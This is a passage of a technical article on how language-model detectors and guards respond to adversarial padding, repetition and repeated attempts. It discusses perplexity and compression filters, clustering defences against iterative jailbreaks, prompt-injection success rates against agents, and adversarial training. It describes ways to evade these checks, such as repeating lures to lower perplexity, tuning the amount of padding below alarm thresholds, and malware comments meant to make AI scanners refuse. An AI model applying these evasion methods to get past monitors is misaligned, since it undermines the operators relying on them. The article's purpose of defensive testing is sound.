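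The recalculation is also limited to 0, 1 and 20 comments, because Cloudflare did not publish results by file size for 1,000 comments. It corrects only for size, but other features of the scripts, such as phishing or proxy code, could affect both how often models flag a file and how they respond to lures. The tables also don't allow a proper margin of error, because every run judged the same 100 scripts.

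StatsDirect's *Direct Standardization* warns that such adjusted rates are unreliable when the numbers are small. The group between 500 KB and 1 MB has only three scripts. Its fall of 7.2 points is the largest change in the size table, but it appears to be a change from 17 of 24 verdicts to 14 of 22. Even an error of 30 points in this group would move the adjusted averages by less than one point, but the group is too small to support any conclusion about medium-sized files.

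The raw comparison has been repeated more often than its caveats. Techzine, a trade publication, reported that detection "nearly halves" when lures make up less than 1% of a file. In the published figures, detection falls by about a fifth, from 67.3% to 53.3%, and file size may explain most or all of that drop.

Cloudflare could test the effect of share properly by comparing every variant with its original script and then reporting the change by share within each size group.

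### What 1,000 comments did

The rise at 1,000 comments is better supported than the dip at 20. All seven models flagged more scripts at 1,000 comments than at 20, and the average rose by 7.1 points.

Nearly all of this increase must have come from the 46 larger files, because the models already flagged 99.3% of files under 500 KB with 20 comments. Catching the rest of those small files would add less than half a point to the average. Detection of the larger files would have to rise by about 15 points, from roughly 29% to 43%. This inference relies on two tables that do not cover quite the same runs, but the gap between smaller and larger files is wide.

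This result also counts against the idea that the share of a file taken up by comments matters more than their number. The seven models missed about 178 of 700 scripts with 1,000 comments, but the two rows for shares over 25% contain only about 11 misses across all volumes. So most of the large files with 1,000 comments must have had shares below 25%, and detection in large files still rose. Repeating the same claim hundreds of times may make a model more likely to flag a file, even if most of the file is ordinary code.

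On average, adding false safety claims to malicious code does not help an attacker. Adding one or 20 made little difference to detection, and adding 1,000 raised it. The exception was non-frontier model 1, whose detection rate of 72% was still well below its original 90%.

### Missing verdicts

At 1,000 comments, frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its share table and does not report how many each model gave. If it also left them out of the by-model table, part of the rise at 1,000 comments could come from a smaller denominator.

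If a fraction *u* of frontier model 1's answers were malformed and 76% of the valid ones were "malicious", it flagged 0.76 × (1 − *u*) of all the scripts. At *u* = 12%, this is 67%, the same as with no comments. Frontier model 3's rise from 62% to 75% would disappear at *u* = 17%. Without these two models, the average rise between 20 and 1,000 comments is still 6.6 points.

Failure rates of this size do occur. WildGuard gave no valid answer on about 40% of Chen and colleagues' longest inputs. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of how LLMs process many items at once, reports nearly 30% parsing problems for one recent model. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages bias an LLM's judgments, reports failures in a better way, giving both the overall share of unparseable answers (7.09%) and the rate in each condition (6.29% to 9.71%).

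As with WildGuard, the damage from missing verdicts depends on how the operator handles them. Frontier model 1 failed to give a verdict 12% of the time, so it would stop 67% of attacks if the operator allowed scripts without a verdict and 79% if the operator blocked them. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes malware from 2026 that contains a comment meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue, so a tester who drops refusals from the results may be dropping successful attacks.

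### Language

Cloudflare also compared 1,000 comments in five languages. The average detection rate across the seven models was 73.3% with Estonian comments, 74.6% with English, 75.4% with Arabic, 76.3% with Chinese and 78.3% with Russian. These differences are smaller than many of the differences between models.

Individual models varied more. Non-frontier model 3 flagged 68% of scripts with English comments and 82% with Russian ones, and Cloudflare says the model treated the Russian text as a sign of social engineering. Non-frontier model 2 flagged more scripts with English comments (91%) than with comments in the other languages (84% to 89%). Frontier model 1 flagged 76% in English and 83% in each of the four other languages, so it may have been reacting to foreign-language comments in general.

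Comparing four languages with English in seven models makes 28 comparisons. After correction for that number, the 14-point difference in non-frontier model 3 would be significant by the exact test only if no more than two scripts differed in the opposite direction. Most of the other differences are much smaller. Cloudflare says frontier model 2 was biased against Chinese and Arabic comments, but at 1,000 comments it flagged 69% of the scripts with Chinese comments, 67% of those with Arabic and 68% of those with English.

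The number of comments may not be a fair measure across languages either. In the most common text encoding, Russian and Arabic letters take two bytes each and most Chinese characters take three, so the total size of 1,000 comments can change when they are translated.

### Other tests of false safety claims

Thornton's main experiment is the closest comparison. It used 100 short code samples, each with one vulnerability, and added comments falsely claiming that a security review had approved the code. Across eight models, the change in detection ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 5, and no change was statistically significant. This agrees with the recalculated averages for Cloudflare's data, but finding a vulnerability is a different task from recognising a malicious script, and Thornton did not vary the number of comments.

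False assurances can still reduce detection when they are more credible. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave LLMs notes from a code-analysis program, some of them fabricated to indicate that a missing safety check was present. The false notes lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. Each false note made a specific claim about the code and appeared to come from a trusted tool, whereas Cloudflare's comments made general claims inside the suspect file.

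Skill and persistence seem to matter too. Liu and Gao describe an earlier study in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over repeated attempts, hid 32 of 33 vulnerabilities from automated reviewers, while blunt templates sometimes backfired. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 samples of real malware from four families for the security company Cisco Talos and found that the best techniques for influencing AI analysis steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. A curve measured with generic safety notices may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector will respond to a single, more believable claim.

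## Detecting repetition and abnormal volume

In Cloudflare's test, 1,000 comments made language models more likely to flag a script, but a short program can measure that much repetition directly. Five signals change as an attacker adds text: the length of the input, the share of repeated word sequences, the compression ratio, the number of near-duplicate submissions, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. None of these signals measures harm, and many harmless inputs trigger each one.

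Search engines faced this problem early because some site owners stuffed their pages with popular words to rank higher. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) tested several of these signals on 17,168 English-language pages. They had labelled the pages by hand, 13.8% of them as spam.

### Length

A length alarm counts words, tokens or bytes and compares the count with normal traffic. Suppose 99% of the harmless messages to a support desk are under 800 words. An alarm at 800 words then flags 1% of harmless messages and any message an attacker has padded with 1,000 words of filler. The same limit would flag nearly everything on a service that receives contracts, so operators need a separate limit for each type of input.

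Page length alone was a poor sign of web spam. The median page had 281 words, and 12.7% of pages had at least 1,000. Spam was more common among longer pages, but it made up less than half of the pages in almost every length range, so flagging pages by word count would mostly have caught legitimate ones. Title length was a better sign. Most pages with titles of at least 24 words were spam, although only 1.2% of pages had titles that long. A tester can apply the same idea by measuring the length of comments, headers and metadata separately from the rest of the file.

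Harmless inputs that trigger a length alarm include server logs, licences, data tables and bundled code, in which a build tool has merged a program and its libraries into one file.

### Repeated word sequences

To measure repetition, a program can list every run of *n* consecutive words and calculate what fraction of them are repeats:

repeated share = 1 − (distinct sequences / all sequences)

If "the cat sat down" is written three times in a row, the 12 words contain ten three-word sequences, but only four distinct ones, so the repeated share is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. A simpler measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of distinct words divided by the total, here 4/12, or 33%. This ratio falls as any text gets longer, because common words recur, so a tester should compare it only between texts of similar length.

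Adding ordinary text to a file lowers the proportion that is repeated, just as filler lowers the proportion that is payload, but it has less effect on a count. If a program counts how often the most frequent ten-word sequence occurs, 1,000 copies of a lure give a count of at least 1,000, however much code surrounds them. Harmless files can also have high counts. A bundle may include the same licence notice once for each library, and a log may record the same event every minute.

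*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes human from machine writing using newer repetition features, including the distances between repeats, the compression ratio as more of the text is included, and the change in that ratio after the text is shuffled. A classifier that used such features was 93% accurate at sorting texts into human, GPT and Llama. Finding attacks is a different task, but the features take little compute, and the change after shuffling helps to distinguish repeated passages from a small vocabulary.

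### Compression

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy. Ntoulas and colleagues measured redundancy as

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

Suppose a 500-byte paragraph compresses to 300 bytes and each further copy adds 5 bytes. A file with 100 copies shrinks from 50,000 bytes to 795, a ratio of 63. If those copies are in a file with 950,000 bytes of code that compresses at 3 to 1, the ratio of the whole file is only 3.15, against 3 without the copies. A tester should therefore compress sections of a large file separately as well as the whole. Gzip matches text only within the previous 32 KB, so it misses copies that are further apart. A count of word sequences across the whole file does not have this limit.

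The average web page had a compression ratio of 2.11. Of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4.0, 70% were spam. Compression ratio was the best single signal in the study, but a classifier that used it alone found only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate pages (about 2.5%). The best classifier that combined many signals found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the legitimate pages.

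For ordinary prose, the ratio depends heavily on the texts in the sample. Two recent studies of AI-written text invert the ratio, dividing compressed size by original size, so lower values mean more repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports averages of 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports the opposite order, with 0.628 for correctly classified human texts and 0.535 for correctly classified machine texts. It attributes the signal's instability to differences in length and subject. Such differences make a threshold close to the normal range unreliable, though an alarm for extreme repetition can still work.

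Structured data is a common cause of false alarms. *Spectral-LSH* (2026), which describes a method for shortening prompts, proposes testing the method on naturally repetitive inputs: data records with the same field names, code files with standard import lines, tables that repeat names, and retrieved documents that duplicate facts. Weaker models also often fill their context windows with redundant reasoning, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), so an agent's transcript may look padded even when nobody has attacked it.

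Text can also compress well without containing copied passages. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) checks for redundancy in medical text by tracing each token to its source and running four compression programs. According to the paper, the two methods should agree only where the redundancy comes from repeated content, because compressors also exploit other kinds of predictability.

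### Near-duplicate submissions

Attackers who revise a prompt after each rejection spread the repetition over many inputs, each of which may look normal by itself. An operator has to compare inputs with one another to find such a series.

One method measures the similarity of two inputs by dividing the number of word sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. "Please reset my account password today" and "please reset my account password now" each contain four three-word sequences. They share three of the five distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.6.

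Rewording defeats this comparison, so other systems compare meaning. A language model turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

For the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

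Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defence of this kind. The defence adds each query to the most similar existing group if the similarity is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new group. When a group reaches five queries, a second LLM checks whether a sample of them together amounts to an attack. If it does, the defence blocks every later query that falls into that group.

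They ran two automated attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt, limited to 250,000 and 9,600 queries respectively for each of 35 harmful requests. Against a classifier that judged each query separately, the attacks found a prompt that passed for 77% and 80% of the requests. The grouping defence cut these rates to 0% and 9%. Once the defence blocks a group, the attacker gets the same answer to every query in it, so further revisions reveal nothing. Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues designed against this defence succeeded on up to 100% of the requests.

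Harmless users also send similar requests. Newsletters, automatic alerts and form letters are nearly identical by design, and software often resends a request after a timeout. If the defence blocks a group that contains both attacks and ordinary questions, it also blocks everyone who later asks about the same topic. How the second LLM classifies the group therefore matters more than the number of similar queries.

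### Perplexity

Perplexity is computed from the probability that a language model gives each token, based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)]

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for predictable text and usually high for gibberish.

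Perplexity and compression can give conflicting results because a language model draws on what it learned in training, while gzip uses only the text being compressed. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, machine text was harder to compress than human text but had lower perplexity (30.2 versus 40.0).

A whole-input filter computes one perplexity for the entire text by averaging over tokens, so ordinary text dilutes an odd passage. Suppose 500 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3, a perplexity of about 20, and 25 strange tokens average 9, a perplexity of about 8,100. The average over all 525 tokens is 3.29, so the overall perplexity is only about 27. A windowed filter computes perplexity separately for short stretches and keeps the highest value. With ten-token windows, it would return about 8,100.

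*LatentBreak* (2025) compares both filters, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, on an attack with roughly these proportions. The whole-input filter did not reduce the attack's success rate on any of 13 language models. The filter with a ten-token window reduced it from 88% to zero on Mistral-7B but left it at 82.4% on Qwen-7B.

Those filters used the model under attack to compute perplexity, and some models were much better at this than others. The researchers also tried using one model to protect all the others. The attack's average success rate was 0.8% with the best model and between 6.2% and 48.5% with the rest. The researchers picked the best model by its results on these same attacks, so new attacks might succeed more often against it.

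Checking text in windows also produces more false alarms as the text gets longer, because a single flagged window is enough to flag the whole text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* calculates that a 1% chance of a false alarm per window becomes 98% over 402 windows. In *LongPIBench*, most detectors that checked text in segments missed more attacks as the segments got larger and flagged more harmless text as they got smaller. With perplexity, a large window makes a short odd passage harder to detect, while a single rare name can trigger a false alarm in a very small one.

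Harmless text with high perplexity includes code, web addresses and mathematics, along with the long identifiers and random-looking keys in many logs.

### Unreadable and readable attacks

Perplexity filters became a common defence against suffixes, usually gibberish, that a search algorithm had optimised to make a language model obey harmful requests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole-input filter and one with ten-token windows on prompts with 20-token suffixes, using five models. Both filters caught practically all of these prompts.

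The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions. Averaged over the five models, the whole-input filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many prompts to discard.

They then tuned the attack to keep perplexity low. At one setting, the tuned suffixes nearly always passed the whole-input filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. They also varied the suffix length and found that ten tokens worked better than five or 20:

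| Suffix length | Worked on the model | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the other two percentages. A five-token suffix is presumably too short for the search to change the model's behaviour, while a 20-token suffix has more tokens that must all look ordinary.

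Attacks in readable language are much harder for these filters to catch. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed perplexity only on the email that might contain an injection, so the rest of the prompt could not dilute it. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the filter caught 68.75% of unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the attacks from two methods that write ordinary sentences. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 75% of the unreadable attacks. When they tested the filter with Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

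Shi and colleagues got the best results with 20-token windows, which caught 90.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Jain and colleagues had found that 10-token windows worked best on average, so the best window size probably depends on the attacks and the harmless text in the test.

Readable adversarial text was just as hard to detect in another study. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tested ways to raise the scores that an LLM gives to written answers. They set a ten-token windowed filter to flag at most 5% of unaltered answers. It flagged 96% of answers with a machine-optimised phrase, but only 9% of padded answers, 7% of those with a false claim of popularity and 12% of those that cited an invented book.

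*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes a similar pattern with another filter, which readily blocked conspicuously odd requests but let through many that resembled normal ones.

Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because attacks can be more fluent than harmless text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), the harmless documents in one collection had a mean perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while documents planted by an attacker averaged 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). The planted documents were also more fluent than the clean ones in a collection of financial texts, where an alarm for unusually low perplexity would have flagged many reliable passages.

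### Why repetition lowers perplexity

A language model can predict a second copy of a passage from the first. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) tested this with GPT-2 on passages of 10 to 570 words, repeated up to 15 times where the model's input limit allowed. The model's predictions were almost perfect after only a few copies. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that even repeating just the last token of each sentence once significantly lowered perplexity.

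Repeating an odd passage can lower the perplexity of the whole input enough to avoid detection. For example, if the first copy has an average negative log probability of 5 per token, its perplexity is 148. If every later copy averages 0.1, two copies together average 2.55, a perplexity of about 13, and ten copies average 0.59, a perplexity of 1.8. An alarm set at a whole-input perplexity of 50 would flag one copy but miss two. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports this effect for malicious documents. Their average perplexity was 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean documents, until repetition brought it below the detection threshold.

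A windowed filter that keeps the highest score is less vulnerable to repetition, because later copies cannot change the token probabilities in the first. If the first copy contains a strange passage, its windows still score high. Readable lures have no high-scoring windows, and repeating them lowers the average score further. A tester can plot the average token probability for each successive copy to see how quickly the signal disappears. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) applies this measure to as many as 100 copies.

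Repetition raises the compression ratio and lowers perplexity, so the two checks complement each other. Ntoulas and colleagues scored web pages by how common their three-word sequences were across the web, and found that spam was more frequent at both extremes. They attributed the very common sequences to pages that repeated themselves and the very rare ones to random text. Text that appeared many times in the model's training data, such as a standard licence, can also be predictable the first time it appears in an input.

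A separate repetition check is also useful because the main detector may misclassify repeated text. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition alone caused five of nine small guard models to change their verdicts from malicious to harmless on some prompts.

### When to block and when to review

Most volume alarms should send an input for closer review rather than block it, because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are malicious, and an alarm flags 60% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. Blocking everything it flags would stop 60 attacks and 1,998 harmless inputs.

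Suppose a slower, more accurate detector reviews only the flagged inputs, catching 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless inputs. The system then blocks 54 attacks and about 100 harmless inputs. The second detector reads only about 2% of the traffic, so it can use far more computation per input than the first. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences, or using them to help identify malicious users.

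Human review can also catch attacks that a statistical filter misses. Alazraki and colleagues asked 16 people who knew the possible attacks to read a sample of the answers. The reviewers flagged all of the answers with false popularity claims and 96% of those with invented citations, but only 49% of the padded ones. They also flagged 12% of the unaltered answers, so even informed reviewers would make too many errors to screen all traffic.

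The reviewer needs to see what triggered the alarm, such as the repeated passage and how many times it appears, or the window with the highest perplexity. If the reviewer receives only the full input, the surrounding text could hide the payload from them as it did from the first detector.

Blocking on volume alone makes sense where legitimate users have no reason to send so much text, such as 5,000 words in a postcode field. An operator can also reasonably reject an exact copy of an input that a reviewer has confirmed as malicious. If an input is too long for the detector to read in full, the operator should refuse it or have all of it checked.

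Whether other alarms justify blocking an input depends on their measured false positive rate for that type of input. A compression threshold that almost never flags customer emails may flag most database exports. The operator can set separate limits for emails, code and tables, and treat several independent alarms as stronger evidence than one. But repetition and a high compression ratio often have the same cause, so they should not count as independent evidence.

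A normal volume reading should never lower an input's risk score, because a single believable safety claim barely changes the length or compression ratio of a large file and may have lower perplexity than the code around it.

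## Which amounts an attacker will choose, and training for them

Volume alarms give attackers a reason to add less text, so a test that uses only huge amounts may miss the attacks a detector will face. To choose better amounts, a tester needs to know when adding more text helps the attacker.

The simple argument is that if some added text lowers the detector's score, more will lower it further. Text costs almost nothing, so the attacker should add as much as the input allows. This argument has four premises:

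1. Each addition still lowers the score.
2. The extra volume does not raise an alarm.
3. The payload still works.
4. Better-chosen text could not do the same job with less.

### Where the argument fails

In a filter that sums word weights, each new good word the attacker adds lowers the score further. In many other detectors, the detection rate eventually levels off, and the attacker gains nothing by adding more. For example, extra copies of a word have no effect on a filter that checks only whether the word is present, and neutral filler cannot lower a score that is the maximum over windows of the text. Detection can also rise again as more text is added, as in Meyer's spam test, where it was lowest at about 50 random words.

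When a detector truncates its input, detection drops suddenly once added text pushes the payload past the input limit, so a tester should try amounts just below and just above that limit.

Detection that stays level as the amount of adversarial text grows is good news only if it is high to begin with, because a detector near chance has little performance to lose. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* removed the guard's 256-token limit, but its AUROC at checking answers was still only about 0.46 to 0.56, close to chance.

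If volume can raise an alarm or stop the payload from working, the best amount for the attacker may be somewhere in the middle. The attack succeeds only if it passes the detector, avoids the volume alarm and still does its job, so its chance of success is the product of three probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Words added | Passes the detector | Avoids the volume alarm | Payload works | Attack succeeds |
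|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 20% | 98% | 100% | 20% |
| 500 | 50% | 90% | 95% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 50% | 90% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 2% | 60% | 1% |

The attacker's best amount here is about 500 words. A tester who tried only 0 and 5,000 words would see the attack's success rate fall from 5% to 1% and wrongly conclude that padding is harmless. The same trade-off appeared in a real test by Jain and colleagues, where ten-token suffixes worked better than both shorter and longer ones. Cloudflare's claim that about 20 comments work best would be another example, but the evidence comes mostly from one model.

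How quickly added text stops the payload from working depends on the type of attack. Comments don't change what a script does, so an attacker can add thousands of them to malicious code. But a prompt injection must still influence a model despite the added text, and a phishing email must still persuade its reader. For these attacks, a tester needs to measure both whether the detector flags the payload and whether the payload still works at each amount of added text.

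Attackers who choose their text well may not need much of it. Nine well-chosen words could replace hundreds of common ones against a spam filter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar gain from tailoring prompt injections to an AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on a separate set.

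An attacker who uses a lot of adversarial text may therefore know little about the detector. Alarms triggered by large amounts of text will stop such attackers but miss better-informed ones, so a test also needs short, carefully chosen adversarial text.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep each input short and send many of them. If a detector catches each attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is

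1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep this chance down to 5%, the detector would have to catch about 99.95% of attempts.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts to inject instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. Probes that screen for injections cut the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario.

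Real attempts are not independent, partly because some payloads are easier to catch than others. Suppose 1% of payloads always pass and the rest never do. The average pass rate is 1%, but trying each payload 100 times still gets only 1% of them through. In general, if the chance of passing varies between payloads and the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, the formula for independent attempts overestimates the risk.

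*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. The table applies this model to three cases in which the average chance per attempt is 1%. The last two columns use beta distributions with parameters (1, 99) and (0.1, 9.9).

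| Attempts per payload | Same chance for every payload | Chances vary moderately | Chances vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |

Under this model, a tester can predict the success rate after many attempts, *N*, from a smaller number, *n*:

success at *N* = 1 − (1 − success at *n*) × (*n* / *N*)^α

The exponent α is the first parameter of the beta distribution. When it is small, many payloads have almost no chance of passing, and success grows slowly. Feng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, using 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000 attempts. The average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger after 15, so a ranking based on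 single attempts can be wrong.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% after ten, close to the reported figure, but 99% after 100. The rates for ten and 100 attempts imply an α of about 0.25, which would put success at about 79% after 1,000.

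In CAISI's test, the average success rate across five tasks rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts. It would have reached almost 100% if the attempts had been independent. Anthropic's card has a similar result for web browsing. With ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 26 scenarios, but the 29 successes came from only ten. Successful attempts can also share a cause. In 21 of the 29, a safety classifier had passed the session to an older model, which then followed the injection.

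Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts, as the revised attacks in *BrowseSafe++* did against GPT-5.5. A tester should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts, both with and without feedback to the attacker.

Per-account limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make and the feedback available for revising them, but they don't change the chance that a given attempt passes. Under the formula for independent attempts, a cap of ten attempts per account lowers an attacker's chance of success from 63% to about 10% with one account. With ten accounts, the attacker can make 100 attempts, and the chance is 63% again. If the operator suspends accounts after three flagged inputs, an attacker needs about 34 accounts to make 100 failed attempts.

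Suspending accounts also affects harmless users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless inputs has about an 8% chance of at least three flags. At 0.1%, the chance is about 0.015%. Both figures assume that false positives are independent, but they probably cluster among people who write about topics such as security, so those users face a higher risk.

A limit on each recipient's account does little against an email sent to many people. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same injection to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Identical copies usually all pass or all fail, so these are not a thousand independent attempts. The operator has to count such messages by sender or by content.

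### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data, paired with the correct response. Long attacks take more computation to generate, so it would help if training on short ones also protected against long ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues studied this in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), using the kind of optimised suffix that Jain and colleagues tested.

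Their theory gives a bound, or upper limit, on the error that an attack can cause. The bound depends on the ratio

√*M*_test / *M*_train,

where *M*_test is the suffix length in the attack and *M*_train is the suffix length in training. In words, the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same.

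For a 120-token attack on a model trained with 20-token suffixes, the ratio is √120 / 20, or 0.55. With five-token training suffixes, it would be √120 / 5, or 2.19.

The proof applies to a much simpler system than a real language model. It uses a transformer with one layer of linear attention, whose prompt contains *N* examples of a linear relationship between inputs and outputs. The model must predict the output for a new input. The attacker appends *M* more examples and shifts their inputs by up to a fixed distance. The squared error is then at most

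*O*(*d*) + *O*(*d*² / *N*) + *O*(*N*² × *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴),

where *d* is the number of values in each input and *O* means "at most a constant multiple of".

The last term contains the fourth power of the ratio. The attacker's influence on the prediction grows with *M*_test, so its contribution to the squared error grows with *M*_test². Training on attacks reduces the model's reliance on the examples by a factor proportional to *M*_train², which reduces the squared error by a factor proportional to *M*_train⁴. Cutting the training length from 20 to 5 therefore makes the last term 256 times as large.

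The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so this does not mean that attacks succeed 256 times as often. The bound also does not show that the trained model remains useful, because a model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would satisfy it too, with an error that fits within the first term. A detector that flags everything is the equivalent, so testers have to measure false positives after adversarial training.

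Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with suffixes of 5 to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attack suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in all experiments. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

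Their results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, show how training changes the value of extra length:

| Attack suffix | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Ratio | Trained on 20 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 92% | 11% | 0.45 | 12% | 0.11 |
| 20 tokens | 99% | 30% | 0.89 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 40 tokens | 96% | 53% | 1.26 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 120 tokens | 98% | 68% | 2.19 | 7% | 0.55 |

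Longer suffixes gained the attacker little against the model without adversarial training, because five tokens already worked on nearly every request. They helped greatly against the model trained on five-token suffixes, but not at all against the one trained on 20-token suffixes. A tester who tried only five-token suffixes would have judged the two trained models equally robust.

Across the five smaller models, attack success correlated with the ratio at over 0.7 when the attack and the training used the same search method. This supports the general idea but not the square root specifically, since other measures that rise with attack length and fall with training length would also correlate with success. With other search methods, the correlation was often weaker or absent, in some cases because training had already reduced success to nearly zero.

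Lengthening the training suffixes did not help much against attacks that reword the whole request. One such attack succeeded on 84% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B, on 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and on 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the theory to a method that requires less computation and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of searching for actual tokens. Again, the proof uses linear transformers and the experiments test whether models refuse harmful requests.

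Neither study tested a separate detector. Fooling a detector is a different task from making a model comply, so we need tests to see whether the results transfer. The longest suffix had 120 tokens, and the proof assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the prompt, so the ratio can't be applied to thousands of words of padding.

Under the square-root rule, if a detector trained on 50-word lures holds up against 200-word lures, one trained on 100-word lures should hold up against 800-word lures, because the square root of the attack length, divided by the training length, is 0.28 in both cases. A tester can check this prediction, and the test should include harmless text of the same lengths.

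Adversarial training can work for a separate detector, though the evidence does not concern length. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a classifier that removes malicious sentences before an AI agent reads them. Training with either reworded attacks or small changes to the classifier's numerical inputs made it more robust to attacks adapted to the defence. In banking tasks, the attack success rate fell sharply with almost no loss of useful work, but in GitHub tasks, a modest improvement came with a large loss.

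### Choosing the amounts to test

A test should cover small, intermediate and extreme amounts, along with the worst amount that a search can find within a stated budget. The small amounts should include a single believable lure, because a skilled attacker may need only one.

Intermediate amounts should increase by a constant factor, since nobody knows in advance whether the worst amount is ten lures or 1,000. A series such as 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 covers that range with eight conditions. Cloudflare's results by model jump from 20 comments to 1,000, so they could miss a dip or peak in between. Chen and colleagues avoided such gaps by doubling the input length at each step.

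The largest amount tested should be the most text that the deployed system accepts. Testers should also include amounts just below each alarm threshold, because an attacker who discovers that an alarm triggers at 800 words can stop at 799.

A search can then vary the wording, amount and position together to find combinations that a fixed grid misses. Its result is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget, which includes more than the number of attempts. Anthropic reports results for two versions of its automated attacker, each with 200 attempts per scenario. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning and no probes, the older version succeeded in 7 of 40 scenarios and the newer one in 36.

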